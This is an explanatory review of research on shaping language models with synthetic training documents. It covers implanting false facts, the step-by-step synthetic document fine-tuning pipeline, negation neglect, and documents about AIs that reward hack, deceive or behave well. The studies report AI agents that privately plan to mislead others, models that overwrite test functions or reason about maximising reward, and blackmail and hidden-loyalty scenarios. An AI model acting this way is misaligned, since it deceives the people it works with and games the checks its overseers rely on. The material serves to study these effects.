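
Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained models on descriptions of other people, whereas the fine-tuning methods described so far mostly showed models how to respond. They wrote four sets of synthetic documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. The sets differed only in the motive attributed to users. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit others. In the remaining two, the motives were legitimate self-advancement and simply completing the task.

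The models then played a trust game, in which one player starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another. The amount sent triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. When the models had no record of the recipient's past behaviour, the model trained on documents about exploitative users (the antisocial model) sent less to people than the model trained on documents about helpful users (the prosocial model).

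The difference depended on whether a person decided how much to return. After seeing ten exchanges in which the recipient had returned little, the antisocial model sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. After ten generous exchanges, it sent $7.30 to a person but $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant, while the prosocial model sent about $8.60 to each. Both models predicted similar returns from the AI user, about $15 if they sent the full $10, so their predictions don't explain why they sent different amounts.

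In a fishing simulation, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit. If each agent caught 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons grew back to 100. Groups of unmodified models sustained the fish stock for all 12 months, but none of the 15 groups with one antisocial agent did. That agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. All the models had first received brief reinforcement learning on tool use, which evidently didn't remove the effect.

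These results support the strong claim, because descriptions changed decisions in games that the documents weren't about. But the changes didn't always match the descriptions. Both trained models sent more to strangers than the original model did, and groups of only prosocial agents sustained the lake in only 6 of 15 runs. The antisocial model saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, yet it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did.

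Two of the controls make simpler explanations less likely. Removing descriptions of how the assistant behaved did little to reduce the distrust or prevent the collapse of the lake. Training on stories of undeserved misfortune, which are also negative in tone, didn't produce the same beliefs or behaviour.

The researchers also varied the share of antisocial documents in the training text. With 1% antisocial documents, the model endorsed the documents' claims about users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. The effect on trust was less regular. The model sent a stranger $4.38 on average with 1% antisocial text and $3.51 with 100%.

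Most of the main results also held for a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, but the contrast between people and devices was weaker. After a record of low returns, the antisocial OLMo sent $3.50 to the device and $1.50 to the person. The prosocial OLMo sent the device more, $6.50, whereas the antisocial Qwen had sent the device more than the prosocial Qwen did.

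## False facts implanted by prompt and by training documents

Many of a model's dispositions depend on what it believes about itself and its situation, as Kumar and colleagues' results on trust suggest. For example, an agent might behave worse if it believes nobody checks its work. Factual beliefs are also easier to study than values, because researchers can check whether an answer fits the original claim or the implanted one.

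Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared stating false facts in a system prompt with training a model on documents that contained them. They measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly (generality), whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model represents the fact internally as it represents true statements.

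### Twenty-four facts in four grades

The researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the 24 facts by how plausible each would seem to the model beforehand:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 (they rejected it) |
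| Event after the data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |

The last grade is a weak test because Llama had no knowledge to overcome, and even the unmodified model often gave answers that fitted the false version. The published list for this grade also includes real events, such as the shooting of Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

One of the egregious false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C) instead of 350 °F (about 175 °C). The same account recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

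### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model to predict machine-written texts that treat a chosen claim as true. For the cake claim, the process runs as follows:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which bakers use 450 °F, with supporting background and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document in which the claim could appear, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
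3. For each type, it proposes specific documents, which might include a manual for apprentice bakers.
4. It writes each document in full.
5. It criticises the draft and revises it.
6. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. They train Llama to predict all this text, apart from the tag.

The long description in the first step answers questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Without those answers, the documents could contradict one another.

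The main runs used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. Slocum and colleagues trained the models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the subject where it isn't relevant. Without them, models trained on a false claim about the drug Relyvrio sometimes mentioned it in answers to unrelated questions. The tag lets the model learn to write documents about the claim only when the tag is present. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias towards the subject but also affects how far the model adopts the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the tag and web pages together reduced belief only slightly.

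The researchers also varied the documents. Documents implanted the claim much better when they stated it directly and were consistent with the description. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. So repeating a description may be enough to make a model recite it, while broader use depends on training on documents that present the claim in many settings.

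### Equal guidance for action

To give prompting a fair chance, Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts for each fact, each as convincing as possible. They kept the prompt that worked best on a test in which Llama read the true and false accounts side by side and chose the likelier one. Pasting the description into the system prompt worked less well. They also tried AlphaEdit, a method that directly edits the weights linking a subject to a fact, but it worked poorly on claims with many connected parts.

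The tests of generality used tasks where the implanted fact was relevant but not asked about directly. For the false claim about cakes, these included writing code for a smart oven, advising on safety in a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

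By this measure, prompts worked about as well as documents. Both led Llama to use most of the false facts in its work, though it used the egregious ones less reliably. The result for documents is still impressive because a request to write code looks very different from a textbook page. But a developer who cared only about these tasks would have little reason to pay for 40,000 documents instead of writing one prompt.

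### Beliefs under challenge

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, a system prompt told Llama that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. When asked about the Kansas vote, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it.

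Other tests asked the model to find errors in a text that stated the false claim, or to defend the claim over four turns against Claude Sonnet 4. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. In one debate, the prompted model first defended the Kansas result, then apologised and called its account problematic. Models trained on documents usually maintained the claim and cited supporting details from the invented world.

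Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made no consistent difference, and the model switched its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350 °F was common advice but still answered 450 °F.

The prompted model abandons the false claim partly because its instructions conflict. Its weights still contain the true fact, and a request to ignore what it was taught lets it use that knowledge. This is a weakness of prompts, but it doesn't prove that the trained model believes the claim in any richer sense, since that model might also be pretending.

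Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unmodified Llama to pretend that the false facts were true. It did so convincingly, but often dropped the pretence when a false answer would have caused harm. For subtle facts and for events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the document-trained models kept to the false version much more often than the prompted model did.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) nevertheless argues that implanted beliefs are open to the same doubts about role-play and context as any other belief in a language model. One of Slocum and colleagues' own examples supports this. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

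Belief in the implanted facts also fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. A search that returned the false account moved the unmodified Llama about as far toward the false account on most kinds of fact. The same account had the most influence when it appeared to come from a web search and the least when it appeared in the system prompt. Language models seem to give great weight to an authoritative page in the conversation, whatever they learned in training. A model that keeps an implanted belief when someone argues against it could therefore still abandon that belief when it acts as an agent and looks things up.

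### Evidence from inside the model

The third measure uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state h and estimates the probability that a statement is true:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on 200 ordinary statements that they knew to be true or false, then applied the probe to the implanted facts. After both prompting and document training, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts. A standard probe therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods, even though their results differ greatly when the model is challenged.

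In a harder test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false facts. It missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before then, so it did not distinguish these implanted falsehoods from real knowledge.

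A probe may detect an implanted fact even when the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe appears to have relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that such training makes true and false statements in general harder to separate with a linear probe, which could explain some of the apparent success in fooling probes.

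### The plausibility limit

Training documents were least effective at implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. Models trained on these claims repeated them when answering open questions, but often abandoned them when asked to find an error or to compare the true and false accounts.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict before training how successfully each false fact would be implanted. They gave the unmodified model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false answers. This log-probability explained close to 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

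The persona selection model has no such measurement for characters. If the same relationship holds for characters, a developer could estimate in advance which descriptions a model will resist. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found a similar limit without any training. Less plausible claims were harder to spread through conversation among agents running on Qwen models.

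Training on more documents can help implant less plausible facts. Models typically adopted plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept rising with more. Belief in the egregious claim that programmers routinely skip any code below a comment saying "ignore below" was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated.

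In several model families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, implanting false facts worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones. Teaching a model about the technique beforehand made no difference.

### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that it was invented, and in one version the warning specified exactly which claims were false. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious false facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though Llama readily identified the same documents as false when asked to judge them.

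An instruction to pretend was better at preventing belief in the false claims, but only in conversations. The researchers trained the model on chats in which a system prompt gave the false account, said it was false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of a document reduced belief without fully preventing it.

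Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, builds on work by Mayne and colleagues, who named this problem Negation Neglect. One of their invented claims is that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In Penman's tests on Qwen3-8B, models trained on documents with warnings at the start and end treated the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman suggests that the warnings may have little effect because they make up a small share of the tokens.

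Penman's remedy, called Goggles, leaves the documents unlabelled and changes what the model learns from them. In ordinary training, each document produces a gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights to make the text more likely. Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction to this gradient before the weights change. After training, the developer can remove Goggles and keep an ordinary model.

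Goggles first has to learn what correction to make. Penman gives a teacher copy of Qwen a prompt stating that certain content is fictional, and records its answers to questions about that content. A student copy trains on the unlabelled documents through Goggles and faces the same questions without the prompt. Penman then adjusts the Goggles weights ψ to reduce

L(ψ) = Σ [ KL(claims) + λ KL(other) ]

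The first term measures how far the student's answers about the invented claims are from the teacher's. The second measures how far its answers to unrelated questions have moved from the original model's. The sum runs over stretches of the student's training, and Penman sets λ to 1 to weight the two terms equally. Like context distillation, this method uses a prompted teacher, but Penman needs the teacher only while training Goggles, which then works on new documents.

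The table shows how often models treated the claims as false on four subjects that Goggles had not seen in its own training:

| Training | Sheeran | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not run | Not run |
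| Goggles, no labels | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The labels did not help overall. Goggles averaged 88%, and a second version, which taught the model that Redwood Research had planted the documents as a safety test, averaged 95%. The effect lasted through 656 training steps on the first two subjects, and scores on two general benchmarks stayed within their margins of error.

Context distillation did at least as well where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Goggles takes about 190 hours of GPU time to train and needs a new version for each model and each message. Penman tested it on one fairly small model, using only LoRA. For the novelists and the 50 other inventions, the unmodified Qwen model was also the judge, which makes those scores less certain.

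### Documents that condemn bad behaviour

These results suggest a risk in teaching good conduct through bad examples. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found a model trained on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden misbehaved almost as often as one trained on the same demonstrations without labels. A developer who trains a model on thousands of accounts of an AI blackmailing its operator, each with a note saying that this is wrong, could be teaching it to blackmail.

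Labels may also be least useful where a developer most needs them. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, labels helped only with claims that the model already had strong reason to doubt. AIs that deceive people or resist shutdown are common in fiction, so a model may not find a description of one implausible enough for a label to help.

A label around a document is different from condemnation within it, though. A story about an AI's deception can show the harm it causes and another AI refusing to take part, so that most of the text supports the lesson. Penman's experiments don't cover such stories, and they test what models say about invented claims, not how models behave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing reward hacking without demonstrating it could either increase or decrease it. Until there is better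 evidence, describing the desired behaviour directly seems safer than describing its opposite with a warning.

### From facts to dispositions

Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and note that many safety applications would need connected systems of beliefs or beliefs about what is right. However, facts and dispositions differ less than they seem to. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. On this view, a model that sets an oven to 450 °F in code, recipes and budgets already has a small disposition.

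Motivation is harder to instil than a factual belief. A model taught a false oven temperature gives up nothing by using it, but being honest may require a model to report its own failure. A model could accept the statement "this assistant reports its mistakes" as a fact about itself and still hide a mistake when reporting it would mean failing the task. The tests in which a false answer would cause harm come closest to this conflict, but they set a factual belief against a value the model already had, so they don't show that documents can instil the value.

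Dispositions may also weaken as situations become less like the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political shift weakened as questions moved further from the topics of those conversations, although it still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

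## Training on documents that describe how AI systems behave

A model fine-tuned on invented articles about baking may set an oven to 450 °F in its code. Articles about AI systems differ because they describe the model itself. If a model is trained on thousands of statements that AI assistants are honest, or that they cheat, it may start to behave that way. Such training directly tests the strong claim that describing a pattern is enough to instil it, as long as the training includes no examples of the model giving the described response.

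### Seven fictitious chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration in *Taken out of context*. They were worried that a model could read papers about a safety test during training and later use them to pass it. This would require out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on information learned in training that is not in the current prompt. To measure this ability, they invented seven chatbots and described each in a sentence. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code.

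They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3 on these descriptions and then asked it to reply as one of the chatbots. The prompt included a question and the chatbot's name but not the chatbot's task, and the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%, even though the training data included no demonstrations of the seven tasks. Demonstrations of three other chatbots' tasks didn't help unless the training data also included paraphrases.

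An accuracy of 17% is low, mainly because the models found it harder to act on the descriptions than to remember them. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at behaving that way themselves. A harder test named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine documents linking the company to Pangolin with others linking Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%. GPT-3 had also learned the tasks in pretraining, so the descriptions didn't have to teach it German, for example.

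Another of their experiments suggests that a description can matter more than such scores imply. They trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with the reward

R(y) = s(y) + 10 × g(y)

Here s(y) measures how positive the review y is, from 0 to 1, and g(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models previously trained on the descriptions of Pangolin were writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their reward reached about 9.2. Without the descriptions, models never found the larger reward, and their reward levelled off at about 0.94. The descriptions presumably only had to make the model write in German occasionally, because the reward would then reinforce it.

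### Documents about whether Claude cheats

In January 2025 Hu and colleagues tried the approach from the Pangolin experiment on reward hacking, earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In one, Claude never reward hacks, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude reward hacks whenever it can. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length, but neither included an example of a model doing it.

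The researchers trained several base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that offered a temptation to cheat. One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a classifier checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. The examples in the prompt showed only honest work. The table gives the rate of reward hacking for the largest model in the series, called XL, and for a base version of Claude Haiku:

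| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude never cheats" | After "Claude always cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The results were less consistent in the other models. The documents about cheating didn't increase it in model L, and Hu and colleagues have no explanation for this. The documents about honest work didn't reduce cheating in the smallest model, S, but 10 to 15% of that model's responses were unrelated to the request or drifted away from it anyway. Some of the criteria were also vague. An honest model could fail a check for "overly complex or pretentious language", so part of the 4 to 5% measured at the start may not have been cheating.

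The models wrote their reasoning in a supposedly private scratchpad. In XL, the share of scratchpads with reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating, and to 2.2% after training on the documents about honest work. Some of the honest-work documents presented serving the user as the best way to maximise reward, and the model seems to have picked up this focus on reward along with the good conduct. Developers who use documents that justify honesty by its rewards may therefore get a model that is both more honest and more focused on reward.

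Serious cheating remained rare. In one set of programming tasks, a model could pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. After training on the documents about cheating, Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without training on any documents, it tried in 0.02% of cases.

These overwriting figures come from models whose only later training had rewarded correct formatting. More realistic post-training cut attempts to overwrite the tests to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except in one variant, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Whether milder effects lasted depended on the training method. Models that had read about honest work still cheated less after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, but not after supervised training on sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that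 supervised training erases more because it uses answers from elsewhere, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself. They expect that using both in sequence, as companies do, would weaken the effects further.

An effect that post-training has hidden may still influence later training. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, and afterwards all of them showed little reward-seeking reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both cheating and honest solutions. All the models cheated more, but those earlier trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward far more often. This resembles the experiment with German film reviews, where the description had the most effect once training rewarded the behaviour it described.

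### AI systems in the pretraining text

Hu and colleagues added their documents after pretraining. By then a model has been trained on a lot of text about AI, including film plots about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the idea that such text makes models misbehave by training them to predict that AIs will misbehave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to train. It read 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The four main versions were:

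- a baseline trained on ordinary text
- a filtered version, from which the researchers had removed most text about AI
- a version with added documents about AIs that behave badly, making up about 1% of its tokens
- a version with the same proportion of documents about AIs that behave well

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the new system follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the designing AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety, 2,671 from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. The researchers then had other models use the article questions to write the added documents, in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes either the good or the bad option.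 They produced about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote none from the textbook questions, which served as a held-out test.

Later experiments added the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last two columns give the results after identical post-training, with no system prompt describing the assistant.

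| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, post-trained | Held-out questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
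| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad AIs added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

### Filtering compared with adding documents

Filtering reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes a model somewhat worse on these questions. But the filter was crude: it removed any document that mentioned Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous". This flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including harmless technical articles, and the researchers repeated other documents to fill the gap. The filtered model therefore differed from the baseline in more than its exposure to text about malicious AI.

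Adding good documents worked much better than filtering out bad ones, and it made filtering nearly redundant. After post-training, filtering alone changed how often the model chose the bad option by only four percentage points. A model with both filtering and good documents throughout chose the bad option 4% of the time before post-training and 16% afterwards, slightly more than the 13% for good documents alone.

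Tice and colleagues point out that in many of their good documents, the AI considers the bad option and why it might be tempting, then rejects it. A model trained on filtered data rarely encounters such a choice. This explanation is plausible, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives some reason to be wary of filtering, since it found that filtering harmful content consistently made its models less safe. However, it filtered harmful content in general rather than discussion of AI.

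### Good and bad documents at different stages

The results for the version given stories about bad AIs throughout training understate the harm such stories can do. It scored 51% on the article questions, only six points above the baseline, and did no worse than the baseline on the held-out questions. After post-training, it made fewer bad choices than the baseline.

Bad documents added in midtraining raised the held-out score from 40% to 60%, and those added at the end raised it to 68%. Both models remained about ten points worse than the baseline after post-training. These late additions are evidence against the explanation that the mild result occurred because the web already contains so much text about evil AIs that a little more makes no difference.

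Tice and colleagues offer another explanation, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Yet they say their post-training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on AIs that deceive or seek power. They also acknowledge that the model's rate of bad choices fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though it was still being trained on documents about bad AIs. They trained only one model per condition, so a single unusual run could explain the drop.

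Adding documents in midtraining is also cheaper, because a developer can start from an existing model and needs about 500 million tokens of new documents instead of 5.5 billion. Tice and colleagues conclude that this gives most of the benefit of adding them throughout training. That is clearly true before post-training. After post-training, good documents added throughout had lowered bad choices by 22 points, compared with 11 for those added in midtraining and 20 for those added at the end. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the midtraining version did better, making bad choices 14% of the time compared with 34% for the baseline.

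Post-training also made every model trained on good documents worse. The largest rise, from 6% to 24%, was in the model trained on them during midtraining. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between their documents and the safety data in post-training. If so, ordinary safety training can weaken a disposition that documents describe, even when it doesn't train against that disposition.

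After post-training, training on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code left each model near its previous level. The first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, had reported that such training made the baseline drift back towards its behaviour before post-training. The pattern disappeared with more data, and the researchers wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

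Training on the documents slightly reduced the models' general ability. Average scores across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when models saw good documents throughout training, and to 47% when they saw them late in training. Results on individual benchmarks varied more. Scores on one set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% with documents throughout training.

### What the two-choice questions measure

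Bad choices fell by 34 points on the held-out questions, almost as much as the 36 points on the article questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. This partly answers the obvious objection that the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each article question and then tested the model on those same questions.

The held-out questions still closely resembled the others. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and both covered common AI safety themes such as deception, self-preservation and power. A model that had learned that the AI chooses the cautious option in AI safety dilemmas would do well on both.

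Results with other kinds of text suggest that training documents work better when they resemble the test questions. In one midtraining experiment, Tice and colleagues used public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. In another, they used stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, then told the model that it was that being. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents written from the questions. The researchers acknowledge that similarity to the questions may be the main reason. They also suggest that most of the words in stories describe plot and scenery rather than how the AI behaves. A fair comparison would need short factual documents about situations unrelated to the questions, which they didn't test.

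The good answers are also easy to spot. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues treat this as evidence that the questions are valid. Because the options are so easy to tell apart, a score reflects which character the model takes an "AI assistant" to be, which is what they set out to measure. It doesn't show whether the same model would behave well over a long task with real tools, and they note that the models they tested were too small to attempt one.

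The baseline may also have been easy to improve on. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the bad option 15% of the time without training on these documents, which is close to the 13% that Tice and colleagues achieved with them after post-training.

Other tests showed limits to how far the disposition spread. Before post-training, the model trained on good documents scored lower than the baseline on questions about manipulativeness and psychopathy, but its broader personality hardly changed. Post-training then removed most of the differences in personality between the models. The good documents also did not protect a model from later bad examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the four main versions on reckless medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned.

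### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a model the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad AIs. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

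The three models ranked in the expected order on the two-choice questions. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the good option much more often. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

This ranking did not hold in tests that were less like the documents. In seven tests based on written conversations or scenarios, the models trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs usually scored about the same. The good documents gave better results in a blackmail scenario, but the bad documents did so on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. In tests of agents, which measured behaviour such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

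On the conversational tests, the model behaved at least as well after training on either kind of document as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety in any form may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour more readily in later training. If that is right, the topic of the documents mattered more than the conduct they described, which is evidence against the idea that models copy the AIs they read about.

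This is the strongest evidence against a broad reading of the original result, because it uses the same documents with a more capable model and more realistic tests. It doesn't completely refute that reading, because OpenAI tried only one set of documents, mixed in no other text, and inserted them at only one stage. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may not be enough and that documents explaining a model's specification might work better than fictional scenarios.

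### Concern for animals

Honesty and obedience to overseers are awkward to test in this kind of experiment because ordinary post-training also teaches versions of them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose a value that developers rarely train for. They generated a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, in which competent organisations and AI systems take animal welfare into account. The documents presented this concern as a normal part of good decisions, without ever telling the reader to care about animals.

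The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 of these documents. They trained another copy on a similar number of conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers to questions about animals. Both models then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming, urban planning and unfamiliar species, and a judge model marked the answers on up to 13 criteria. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on conversations.

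Description did better than demonstration here, but the comparison can't show whether the format or the quantity of training made the difference. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens for the model to learn from, while the conversations supplied only 0.19 million because the training counted only the assistant's short replies.

The advantage also wore off quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh continued training both models on ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with animals:

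| Further ordinary conversations | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations about animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

By the end, the two models were indistinguishable. Nothing in the later training encouraged concern for animals, so the rise in the last column shows that part of the score depends on skill at answering questions.

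Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast this with the persistence that Tice and colleagues reported. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. Order can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran an experiment that started from a base model, and ordinary supervised training still greatly reduced that model's concern for animals. The quantity of data is at least as likely a reason. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small set of added weights on a few thousand documents, which is far less text than the hundreds of millions of tokens used in even the late-stage versions of Tice and colleagues' study.

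In the same experiment, reinforcement learning with AI feedback didn't reduce the scores. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the effects of documents survived reinforcement learning better than they survived supervised training.

The animal experiment also tested whether it matters who the documents are about. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote one set in which welfare-conscious decisions lead to good results, with no mention of AI. A second set described AI systems that are trained to be helpful, harmless and honest and naturally develop empathy for other creatures. The second set made the model noticeably more compassionate. A description seems to work better when it is about the character the model will later play, as the persona selection model would predict.

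Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density did, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. This difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Scores for power-seeking, resistance to correction and general ability didn't change significantly.

The measurements deserve some caution because the main test has only 26 questions and nobody has checked the judge's marks against those of human experts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote most of the documents. Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with about 38% for those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The researchers attribute this gap to data quality, but Gemini may also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing.

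### When later training leaves gaps or disagrees

In most of these experiments, later training had little to do with the behaviour that the documents described. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) controlled how the two were related, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. Their documents described dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter with seven clauses. The charter was invented, so the models couldn't have learned it in pretraining.

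After midtraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on choices that demonstrated five of the clauses and never required the other two. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, then followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy midtrained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents evidently made the models more likely to follow clauses that the fine-tuning had not demonstrated, though the models still did not follow them reliably.

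Some of those documents contained worked cases in which a model applied the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with an equal amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models. This may help explain why the general statements about Claude and cheating changed behaviour by only a few points, while documents that put an AI into specific situations changed choices by more than thirty. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used very different tests.

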